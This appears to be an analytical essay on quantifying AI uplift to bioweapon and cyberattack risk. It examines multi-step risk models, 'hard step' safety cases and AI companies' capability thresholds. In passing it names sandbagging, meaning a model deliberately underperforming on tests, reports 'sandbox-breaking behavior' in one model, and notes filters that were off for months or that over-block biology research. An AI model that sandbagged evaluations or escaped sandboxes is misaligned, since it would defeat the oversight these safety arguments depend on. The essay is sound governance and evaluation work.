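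He then supposes that AI raises science graduates' success rate by ten points, the increase his proposed laboratory trial would test for. He also supposes that AI passes a planning test, with a panel of judges rating attack plans by graduates using AI at 7 out of 9. In an earlier exercise, teams with only the internet scored 3.5. The table gives his values before and after he makes these assumptions, with a single figure where the value does not change. The last row gives the product of the values.

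| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| People who try each year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.03% → 0.69% | 0.01% → 0.21% |

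The last row adds up to 0.16% a year before AI and 1.14% after. Righetti's published results are 0.15% and about 1.0%, which differ slightly because they come from 100,000 simulations that draw each value from a range. (His summary table gives 33% instead of 26% for operational success, and those values do not multiply to his totals. Both tables also label the row as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but he defines and uses it as a success rate.)

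In the model, PhDs are fewer than one in a thousand people but account for three-quarters of the estimated risk before AI. After AI, they account for about a fifth, and science graduates account for three-fifths.

The planning test has no visible effect on the figures in the table because Righetti assumes that better planning would raise operational success, but that AI would also bring less able people to that stage, roughly cancelling the gain. This assumption matters a great deal. If operational success doubled to 52% for the two less skilled groups, the annual chance with AI would be about 2% instead of 1.14%.

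### What a one-step trial would have found

Suppose researchers ran only the laboratory trial and found that the success rate of science graduates had risen from 1% to 11%. They might report an elevenfold increase. But if nothing else in the model changed, the annual chance of an epidemic would rise less than threefold, from 0.16% to 0.47%, because most of the original risk came from the PhDs.

The rest of the increase comes from judgements about people and behaviour outside the trial. Righetti assumes that an AI good enough to help science graduates this much would double the success rate of the PhDs and multiply that of everyone else by ten. These changes bring the total to 0.69%. He also assumes that easier work would attract more people, so he doubles the rate of attempts in the two less skilled groups, which brings the total to 1.14%. The trial would therefore measure the cause of less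 than a third of the total increase, and its headline figure would still exaggerate the effect on the risk.

Skill and willingness also interact. Righetti tried changing them for science graduates alone. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year with laboratory success at 10%, and below 33,000 with one person in a million trying each year, but exceeded 100,000 with both changes. Using the point values in the table, more skill alone multiplies the total risk by 2.7 and more attempts alone multiply it by 7.2. Both together multiply it by 65, which is more than three times the product of the separate effects (about 20). This is because PhDs still make up much of the total when only one factor changes, so the total grows by a smaller factor than the graduates' part of it.

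Righetti also considers a third capability, help with finding a more dangerous virus, which would have little effect on what a laboratory trial measures. In his model, it doesn't change the number of people able to make a virus, and it raises the annual chance of an epidemic only from about 1.0% to 1.3%. But he also assumes that deaths per epidemic rise from 2.5 million to 10 million, and expected deaths increase from 14,000 to 52,000 a year.

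### How uncertain the totals are

Righetti's 90% interval runs from 0.02% to 1.4% a year before AI and from 0.15% to 13% after. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model. Their median estimate was 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) before AI and 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) after.

The agreement between these medians is weaker support than it looks, because the reviewers had read Righetti's draft and his figures may have influenced theirs. On several quantities, the ranges that individual reviewers gave did not overlap. Much of the uncertainty in the estimates before and after AI concerns things like how many people want to cause an epidemic, which affect both estimates in the same direction. The overlap between their intervals therefore does not mean that AI might make no difference. The sixfold or sevenfold increase may be more reliable than either total for the same reason,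 although it depends on the assumed knock-on effects.

These central estimates are also medians, but expected harm depends on averages. The ranges extend much further above the medians than below them, so the average annual chance is probably two to three times the median. The death estimates have the same problem. Righetti gives 2,000 expected deaths a year before AI, but multiplying his 0.15% annual chance by 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750.

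### Does any one parameter set a useful ceiling?

One can test each step in the model by keeping its probability of success at the estimated value and assuming that every other step succeeds. If people who would fail try as often as people who would succeed, Righetti's figures imply about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide before AI and 5.2 after. Multiplying the step's probability by these numbers gives the expected number of epidemics a year that the step would allow.

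| Step kept at its estimated value | Before AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory success | 0.017 | 0.19 |
| Operational success | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| Attack becomes an epidemic | 0.53 | 1.0 |
| All three | 0.0016 | 0.011 |

The two steps that stay fixed as AI improves set ceilings far too high to be useful, since either alone would allow an epidemic every year or two. Laboratory success sets a much lower ceiling, about one epidemic in sixty years, but AI raises that ceiling elevenfold. Even without that increase, it is ten times the model's estimate. Most of the protection in this model therefore comes from several moderate obstacles combined and from how few people try.

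The 20% chance that an attack becomes an epidemic is also a weak ceiling because it averages two very different cases. Righetti multiplies a 40% chance that at least one known virus design could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks such a design and an 80% chance that it then causes an epidemic, and rounds the result up from 16%. Such a design either exists for every attacker or for none. If none exists, a thousand attempts with known designs would all fail. If one does, each release has about a 40% chance of causing an epidemic. The 20% figure is therefore too high in the first case and too low in the second. Experts in an earlier survey tended to fall into two camps on whether such a design exists.

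### Two answers for the same cyberattack

For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues could compare step-by-step estimates with an end-to-end result, and the two disagree badly. Their stage figures for taking over a company's network are these:

| Phase | Chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| Reconnaissance | 1.00 |
| Initial access | 0.60 |
| Execution (running malicious code) | 0.50 |
| Privilege escalation (gaining wider permissions) | 0.70 |
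| Lateral movement (spreading to other machines) | 0.65 |
| Collection of data | 0.90 |
| Exfiltration (getting the data out) | 0.85 |
| Impact or monetisation | 0.80 |

The probabilities for the individual stages multiply to 0.084. But Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated network attack in six of ten runs, a rate of 0.60, which is about seven times as high. Anterola and colleagues describe the two numbers as estimates of the same quantity and leave the gap as an open question.

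Luck is not a plausible explanation. If the true rate were 0.084, the chance of six or more successes in ten runs would be less than one in ten thousand.

The stage figures may describe the wrong attack. Anterola and colleagues used them as placeholders for the takeover of a network, but took them from a model by Murray and colleagues of criminals holding a small or medium-sized business to ransom. The difficult phases in the simulation were lateral movement and exfiltration, and varying those two over a plausible range moves the product only between about 0.05 and 0.12. The simulation also provided access to the network and had no victim to extort. Leaving out initial access and impact, and using the highest values for the two difficult phases, gives 0.24, which is still well below 0.60.

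Correlation between stages, which Anterola and colleagues left out of their cyber model, could explain more. Suppose the stage figures are averages over many attackers and targets rather than conditional chances, and that any attacker who gets through the hardest stage also gets through all the others. The overall chance of success would then equal the lowest figure, 0.50, which would often produce six successes in ten runs. This is the most extreme case, and real correlation is presumably weaker.

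Repeated tries are another possible cause of the gap. If the stage figures describe a single try, and the attacker gets one more independent try at every stage, the product rises from 0.084 to 0.47. The model lost little by retrying in the simulation, which had no defenders, but on a well-defended network a failed try might end the attack. Nobody has tested how much of the gap retries account for, but a fairly small difference in the rules could produce most of it.

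For the same reason, 0.60 is probably too high for a real company with good security staff. In another table, however, Anterola and colleagues assume that such attacks already succeed half the time without AI. That is hard to reconcile with 0.084, so it would be wrong to treat 0.084 as the realistic figure and 0.60 as an artefact of the test. The 50% is not a measurement either, because they chose the values in that table to make the total match an estimate of global cybercrime losses.

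The choice between the estimates matters less for the paper's final result. With 0.60, publicly releasing a model as capable as Mythos Preview adds about $68 billion a year in expected harm. With 0.084, it would add about $52 billion, since most of the harm comes from simpler attacks such as phishing. Anterola and colleagues offer all these values as illustrations, but both totals are far above their reference point of $1 billion a year, so a decision based on that comparison would be the same. An estimate for network takeovers alone, however, would change sevenfold.

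### Is AI's help concentrated or spread out?

If AI helped mainly with one stage of an attack, testers could learn most of what they need by watching that stage. Murray and colleagues examined this with nine cyber risk models, which divide attacks into the 14 tactics of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They estimated how much AI would improve each tactic and how it would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage.

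Initial access, execution and impact gained more from AI than the other eleven tactics. But the gains varied a lot within each tactic, and the chance of success was only one of four factors that raised the total risk. In the models, AI also didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. So AI's help is somewhat concentrated in certain stages of an attack, but it raises the risk through all four factors. If AI multiplied each factor by 1.5, for example, the risk would rise about fivefold, while a test of the success rate would detect only a 1.5-fold increase.

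This evidence consists of judgements, and the method may exaggerate how widely AI's effect is spread across the factors, since people who consider each factor in turn may find some reason for it to rise. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. In the scenario that both groups estimated, the models' probabilities were close to the humans', but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers differed more and were often lower. The direction of AI's effect on the volume and success of attacks is therefore more certain than its size.

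AI may not help most at the stages where attackers most often fail. Neither of the difficult phases in the simulated network is among the three tactics with the largest estimated gains. A tester could miss a real increase in risk by watching only the difficult phases, or miss a model getting past the main obstacle by watching only the phases with the largest gains. No single phase in the table above could serve as a ceiling, because the lowest success rate is 50%.

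Anterola and colleagues propose a compromise for biology. A safety threshold would apply when the estimated chance of completing the whole pathway rose by a set factor, such as two, but only if AI's help was concentrated at acquisition, formulation and delivery, where they think the main barriers are. High scores on planning questions would then not trigger the threshold by themselves, but the rule could also miss some increases. If an actor had a 50% chance of planning an attack successfully and AI made that step certain, the overall chance would double without any change at the barriers. The proposal is not usable yet because nobody has produced the estimates for those stages.

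### When the hard step is enough

An assessment of the hard step can replace numerical estimates for the whole pathway if it meets these conditions:

1. The decision depends on whether the risk stays below a limit. If the question is how much risk a model adds, or whether a safeguard is worth its cost, the other steps matter too.
2. Every known route to comparable harm includes the step.
3. The test covers the most capable actors to whom the decision applies, with the best help that AI can give them.
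4. The success rate at the step, multiplied by a deliberately high figure for attempts, stays within the limit even if each success does as much harm as it plausibly could.

For example, suppose that the best-equipped attackers succeed at a step one time in a million with AI's help, that there are at most ten attempts a year, and that we tolerate one success every ten thousand years. The step then limits attackers to at most one success every hundred thousand years on average. An analyst doesn't need to assess the other steps, because they can't raise the risk above the limit.

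Righetti's laboratory step does not meet the third and fourth conditions. A fifth of the PhDs would succeed at it even without AI, and if it were the only obstacle, it would allow an epidemic about every sixty years. No step in the network attack could meet the fourth condition. In both cases the analyst has to combine several obstacles, which requires knowing how they depend on one another and how many people will try.

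If testing shows that AI has made a hard step easier, the developer needs to estimate risk across the whole pathway, even if assessing that step alone was enough before. The step no longer limits risk to its previous level, but the increase could be large or small. In Righetti's model, an elevenfold improvement for science graduates could mean a threefold to sevenfold rise in total risk, depending on what else changes.

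The second condition also requires some knowledge of the whole pathway, because an analyst can't find a way around the hard step by studying only that step. The analyst can leave out the numbers for the other steps but still has to identify the other steps and routes.

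## What must a safety case show if it rests on one hard step?

A developer who thinks one hard step keeps a harm unlikely still has to persuade others, such as a regulator or its own board. Other dangerous industries do this with safety cases. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies that tradition to AI, safety cases first appeared formally in the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers keep a safety case up to date from the start of a system's development until its retirement.

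A safety case that rests on one hard step combines several claims, and each can fail for different reasons. A defeater is a finding that would undermine a claim.

| Part of the claim | Evidence that would support it | Finding that would defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The harm and the actors: what could happen, and who might cause it | Records of past attempts, expert judgement about who could try | A capable kind of actor whom the claim leaves out |
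| The required step: these actors rarely succeed at it | Trials in which capable people fail although the organisers supply everything else | A success rate above the stated ceiling |
| No substitutes: no other route leads to comparable harm | A long search by people with a reason to find one | One workable route around the step |
| No effect from AI: the ceiling holds with AI's best help | Trials with the strongest models and tools, without safeguards | Success above the ceiling with a newer model or better tools |
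| Limited attempts: few people try | Past numbers, with a generous allowance for growth | More attempts than the allowance |
| An expiry date: the claim lapses unless someone renews it | A schedule for new tests, and someone with the power to withdraw the system | A new model, tool or service that arrives before the date |

The claim about substitutes is the hardest to support, because a single workable alternative would refute it and no search can prove that nobody will ever find one. The claim about AI is simpler in one respect, because it doesn't require a comparison group. A ceiling depends on how often people succeed with the model's help, regardless of how much the model contributed to their success.

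### An invented case

Suppose a town's flood sirens sound only when someone turns a key in a guarded control room. A false alarm at night would send thousands of people onto the roads, and up to ten might die. An AI developer wants to show that outsiders using its model will cause no more than one false evacuation every twenty years on average. It makes these claims:

1. The actors are outsiders in groups of up to five, with a year to prepare.
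2. They have to turn the key, and succeed at most 1% of the time. Hired professionals with building plans, uniforms and passes made 300 independent attempts, and all failed.
3. There is no other way to cause such an evacuation. Two teams of engineers each spent a month looking for one.
4. The 1% already includes AI's help, because the professionals used the model throughout with its safeguards removed.
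5. There will be at most four attempts a year. The police know of twenty in the past twenty years, so this allows for a fourfold increase.
6. The case expires after six months, or sooner if the developer releases a new model or the town changes its guards.

Four attempts a year at 1% each give an expected 0.04 false evacuations a year, or one every 25 years, which is within the limit.

The defeaters would raise the risk by different amounts. If attempts rose to eight a year, the town could expect a false evacuation every twelve or thirteen years, which is too often but not drastically so. If someone found a remote test link that let outsiders sound the sirens 10% of the time, the combined ceiling would be about 11% per attempt, and the town could expect a false evacuation roughly every two years. The claim also leaves out the control-room staff. If one of them tried once a decade and succeeded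 nine times in ten, that would add 0.09 false evacuations a year, more than twice the figure for all outsiders.

Three hundred test break-ins would be unusually thorough, but they would support only a modest claim. If the town could tolerate only one false evacuation in ten thousand years and faced four attempts a year, each attempt could have at most a one in 40,000 chance of success. Testers would need about 120,000 failures in a row to support that limit. When the harm is catastrophic, trials of the hard step will rarely be enough by themselves. The developer would also need a physical reason why the step is so hard, or evidence about other barriers.

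### The inability argument

Early safety cases for AI relied on a simpler claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketched an "inability argument": a system poses no unacceptable risk because it isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. The next month, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) worked out this argument in detail for cyberattacks.

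Their template starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and divides it into smaller claims until tests can support them. For familiar kinds of attack, the developer lists scenarios that each combine an actor, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert finds and exploits software flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer cannot test this on real infrastructure, so it uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must find a string of text hidden in a computer system. The model passes if it cannot raise the non-expert's performance to that of a cybersecurity apprentice, the next tier of skill.

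The template focuses on the easiest scenarios, on the reasoning that a model unable to help with those is unlikely to be dangerous in others. Every step from the scenario to the test result also needs its own support. The exercises must resemble real attacks, and the testers must get the best performance they can from the model.

Goemans and colleagues name several ways the argument could fail. Evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks the model does badly. Scores on separate tasks might miss what the skills can achieve together. A state might use private data to train the model further. A future model might underperform on tests on purpose.

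Nobody can list new kinds of attack beforehand, so the template relies on monitoring, a procedure for revising the case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. Harm might come too quickly for this to work, and a company might be reluctant to withdraw a profitable product. If the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it can't withdraw the model, because other people have copies. An expiry date then has little effect, so the original case would have to allow for tools that don't exist yet.

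The template also treats each claim as either true or false. Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching probabilities instead. If the developer in the siren case were 90% sure of each of its first five claims, and its doubts were independent, the chance that all five were true would be only 59%. A false claim would leave the calculated limit without support, but it would not make a false evacuation likely.

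In 2024, developers based their safety assurances largely on what their models were unable to do. They can no longer make that argument about the cyber skills of the strongest models, which have completed AISI's simulated network attack from start to finish. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities in the company's own benchmark. Fable 5.2, the version for general use, has filters that block high-risk tasks such as writing code to exploit a flaw. Goemans and colleagues call a safety argument that depends on such safeguards, rather than on the model's inability, a control argument.

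### When the user supplies the missing ability

Suppose a model translates contracts into Japanese but gets one clause in twenty wrong. A user who can't read Japanese will send the mistakes to the client, but a bilingual lawyer will correct them and still finish much sooner than by translating from scratch, even though the model can't produce a reliable contract by itself.

If a model can do everything in a pathway except one task, a user's chance of success is their chance of completing that task without the model. The model's inability therefore protects only against people who can't do the task themselves or find someone who can.

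Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the predecessor of Mythos 5.2, gives evidence of this from tests related to chemical and biological weapons. The model made mistakes, such as getting scale wrong by a factor of ten, and presented guesses as figures. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of these errors, while others carried them into their plans. Some of Anthropic's science fellows also took part and found that they needed their expertise to ask questions that drew out useful answers.

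Another exercise suggests that the necessary expertise may be less specialised than expected. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. There were only five teams, and the graders judged written plans rather than results. Even so, it would be unsafe to assume that the model's weaknesses stop everyone except leading specialists in the exact field.

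A safety case that considers only novices would not cover users with scientific training, some of whom have already caused concern. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported weapons development. This does not establish that the scientists intended to make a weapon, or that the models gave them anything they lacked.

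### How three companies use hard steps

A company may cite a hard step, or bottleneck, to explain where to place safeguards, when to act, or why the risk is low. It needs the full set of claims only for the last purpose.

xAI uses bottlenecks to decide where to place safeguards, and the June 2026 version of its framework keeps that approach. The company warns that, without safeguards, advanced models could help people "swiftly overcome bottlenecks to weapons development". Evidence that a model could help with these steps would therefore not defeat xAI's approach, but a reliable way past the safeguards or a route that avoids the chosen steps would. xAI plans a full assessment at least once a year and may conduct further reviews after a serious incident, a model update, or a change in the basis for accepting a risk.

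OpenAI's April 2025 framework bases its threshold for action on bottlenecks. As quoted by Anterola and colleagues, it rates a model High for cybersecurity if the model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A model could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws.

The word "scaling" suggests that the bottleneck may limit the number of attacks as well as each attack's chance of success. A model could then reach the threshold by making attacks easier to repeat, even if none became more likely to succeed. A model that doubled the success rate at a bottleneck would double the risk but might not count as having removed the bottleneck. OpenAI's threshold also has no stated baseline, so it is unclear whether a bottleneck still "exists" after another company's model has removed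 it.

Anthropic comes closest to citing a hard step as a reason for low risk. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training produce and use known weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the world's few leading specialists to develop a new weapon. Anthropic calls this scarce expertise "the primary barrier" to such weapons, so a model that reached CB-2 would remove a particular hard step.

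Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 but judges that it falls short of CB-2 because it has few original ideas, has poor strategic judgement and tends to make errors that only an expert would catch. If that judgement is right, it supports the claim that AI has not relieved the bottleneck at the hard step, which is one part of a weakest-link argument. It does not establish how many teams could recruit a specialist, how often teams would succeed without one, or how many would try.

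Anthropic had reached the same verdict on earlier models, but with varying confidence. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced actors produce new weapons. For Mythos 5, it called its verdict "a much less clear judgment" and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help such actors. A model can therefore provide substantial uplift without reaching CB-2, which depends on whether the model can replace a specialist. Anthropic also changed the threshold for new weapons between February and August, according to the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), so verdicts from different months may not be directly comparable.

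The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also argued that the risk was low because a catastrophe would require a well-resourced attempt, success in developing the weapon, and its release. Anthropic considered each event plausible but unlikely, and all three together highly unlikely. This argument relies on multiplying probabilities rather than on one hard step. Anthropic gives no figures, and the events may be linked, since a government willing to break the treaties probably also has the staff and money to succeed. Anthropic itself cites credible evidence that secret weapons programmes already exist.

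Anthropic uses weakest-link reasoning most plainly in a footnote to the same document, where it explains why the assessment leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons. It argues that knowledge can speed up work on chemical and biological weapons much more, whereas nuclear and radiological weapons are "more bottlenecked by access to materials". Anthropic doesn't estimate in the footnote how hard the materials are to get, and on Bunn's illustrative figures, getting them would not be hard enough to support a safety case. Anthropic does say that it is working with the US Department of Energy on nuclear risks.

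### When safeguards carry the weight

When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it kept the extra restrictions on biology research that it had chosen for Mythos 5, even though it judged that neither model had crossed the CB-2 threshold. For CB-1, its case rests on safeguards such as classifiers, which automatically detect and block dangerous exchanges.

A case that relies on safeguards also has defeaters. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic found these filters had been off in its contractors' exchanges for eleven months, and downgraded its February verdict. In February, Anthropic had described regular tests to check that its filters blocked the same content on each of the main platforms offering its models. Those tests were a sensible way to monitor the safeguards, but the gap was in the contractors' exchanges.

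### The outside review of Mythos 5.1

Outside reviewers who examined the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably does not reach CB-2. Their agreement adds only modest support, because they relied on Anthropic's own account of its tests. They were more critical of how the company reached its verdict.

Their main concern was that it depended on the subjective ratings of a few experts, perhaps fewer than ten. Only three rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it zero on a scale from zero to four. No expert gave any model the top rating, which corresponds to a world-leading expert. But even if none of nine experts gives the top rating, as many as 28% of similar experts might.

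The reviewers also suspected that one automated test had understated the model's ability, because they estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources. They objected, too, that Anthropic had not disclosed any independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological capabilities before release, although outsiders had assessed other risks.

They asked for new automated tests for the bottlenecks to catastrophic harm, partly because expert reviews may be too slow to keep up with new models. Such tests would be easier to repeat but would have the weakness that Goemans and colleagues identify in all proxy tasks. A high score would matter only if it predicted success at the real step.

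### Should there be earlier warning levels?

One proposal is to keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add warning levels between them, based on how far AI has eased particular bottlenecks. One reason for adding them is that a company can conclude that its model hasn't crossed CB-2 by pointing to a single missing ability, whereas concluding that it has requires evidence that the model could help a team complete almost the whole pathway, which nobody can ethically test. Even an honest company will therefore tend to decide that its model hasn't crossed CB-2. It may add safeguards anyway, as Anthropic did, but outsiders can't predict when.

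Under the proposal, a company would commit in advance to act on things it can measure, such as how much faster people complete a task with AI or how often an expert has to correct the model. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2, but asks what higher score would have changed the verdict. In one recent exercise, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submitted work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Anthropic's earlier Opus 5.5. A warning level of ten days, for example, would have required the company to respond. Yet no submission so far has scored more than three out of ten for feasibility, so a model could save people more and more time without reaching the main threshold.

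The objection is that early triggers rest on weak evidence. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, for example, results on the intermediate steps would have set off a warning, although the AI group completed the core sequence no more often than the other group. False alarms also lead to restrictions that affect legitimate researchers. Help Net Security reports that Fable's filters block most biology research tasks, although Anthropic recorded about 40% fewer biology blocks with version 5.2 than with 5.1.

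The strength of this objection depends on what a warning makes the company do. Suppose one new model in ten eases a bottleneck, and a test gives a warning for 90% of those models and 20% of the others. Out of a hundred models, the test will give nine correct warnings and eighteen false ones. A warning that is right one time in three may not justify withdrawing a useful product, but it could easily justify an outside review or a larger trial. The company could save its strictest measures for cases in which the review or trial confirms the result.
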